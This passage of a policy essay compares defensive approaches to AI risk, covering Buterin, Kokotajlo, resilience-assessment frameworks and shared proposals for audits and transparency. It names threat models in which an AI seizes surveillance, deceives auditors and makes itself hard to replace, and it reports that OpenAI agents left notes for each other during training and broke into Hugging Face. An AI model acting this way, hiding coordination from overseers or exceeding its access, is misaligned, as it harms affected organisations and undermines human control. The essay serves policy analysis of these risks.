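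Buterin wants defensive technology to "armor the sheep" more than it tries to "hunt down all the wolves". He objects to having a single dominant power watch everyone for threats, which people who worry about dangerous technologies often propose. He argues that this can't work in a world of rival powers, and that a powerful AI could take over the surveillance and turn it against people. An AI would gain much less by taking over protective equipment such as air filters.

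Kokotajlo disagreed with perhaps only this item on Buterin's list of policy implications. He too prefers armor when there is a choice, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armor isn't feasible. He would decide case by case. The British bank robberies support his point, since arrests did more than the banks' own security to limit losses.

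The comparison with murder fails if the murderer is stronger than the police. Nobody could hunt down a superintelligence far ahead of every other system, so in that case Kokotajlo's strategy amounts to never creating one. He wants countries to jointly govern the development of advanced AI, and thinks this could work even if attackers generally have the advantage.

Kokotajlo and Buterin differ mainly over how much defenses could achieve if alignment failed. Both worry about relying on a single dominant AI, and both think hostility to open models is becoming riskier. Buterin also supports alignment research and transparency rules for AI companies, and he suggests a treaty to regulate the most advanced computer hardware, with no exemption for the military.

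### Frameworks for choosing and measuring defenses

Bernardi and colleagues offer a systematic way to list possible defenses. They define adaptation as reducing the harm from AI, taking as given which capabilities exist and how widely they spread. People can *avoid* a harmful use by making it harder or costlier, *defend* against it to reduce the initial harm, or *remedy* the consequences. Against cyberattacks on a power grid, for example, international agreements might help governments catch and deter attackers (avoid), AI might find and patch flaws in the grid's software (defend), and engineers might practice restarting the grid (remedy).

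One example of losing control to AI involves no attack. Companies, governments and armies hand over more and more decisions because AI seems more efficient, until people can no longer oversee the AI effectively. To avoid this, regulators could limit automation in some critical roles until the systems have proved trustworthy, much as new drugs have to pass trials. To defend against it, organizations could require human approval and audit important decisions. As a remedy, government agencies could remove harmful AI systems from positions of power.

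These measures make sense for institutions that drift into depending on AI. They would work less well against an agent that deceived its auditors and made itself hard to replace.

Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose measuring how prepared a country is by combining indicators of its vulnerability (such as dependence on digital services), its ability to cope with an emergency, and its longer-term efforts to adapt. A trial using public data suggested that Australia could improve its medical stockpiles and its government's cybersecurity. But they had no standard for how much resilience is enough, and they could not find a cybersecurity index with useful detail.

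So far the framework covers only cyber, chemical and biological attacks. Gandhi and colleagues considered including loss of control but left it out because researchers have not yet defined it well enough to measure how well a society could deal with it.

Neither framework models how an attacker would adapt to defenses, though Bernardi and colleagues want society to keep reassessing risks and checking whether its measures work. Gandhi and colleagues describe their framework as a "point-in-time assessment", so it can't show what would happen after an attacker had studied a country's defenses.

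National averages are especially misleading about such an attacker. If 95 percent of a country's hospitals install patches within a week, an agent could still look for a hospital among the other 5 percent. Gandhi and colleagues also suggest that AI developers could give less priority to a model's hacking ability in a country with strong cyber defenses. This would be risky with an agent that can attack other countries over the internet. A better assessment would report the weakest hospitals separately and include tests by people who choose their targets after studying the defenses.

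### Measures that both camps accept

In November 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan joined Kokotajlo, Lifland and others to write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk. They agree that nobody has solved alignment and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They would not let current AI systems autonomously control data centers, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions.

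They also want developers to disclose their safety measures and independent auditors to examine models during training as well as at the end. They want stronger protection for whistleblowers and outside safety researchers. Governments should have enough technical expertise to follow what AI companies are doing, and should watch for any company that is rapidly improving its AI in secret.

The events of 2026 strengthen the case for audits during training. OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for each other during training, about two months before they broke into Hugging Face, so an auditor with access to the package store might have noticed in time. Keeping AI from controlling data centers also matters because it preserves people's ability to shut down a misaligned agent.

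The two camps still disagree about how long such measures would be enough, which is no reason to delay them. But in May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had not yet seen concrete federal action even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety research.
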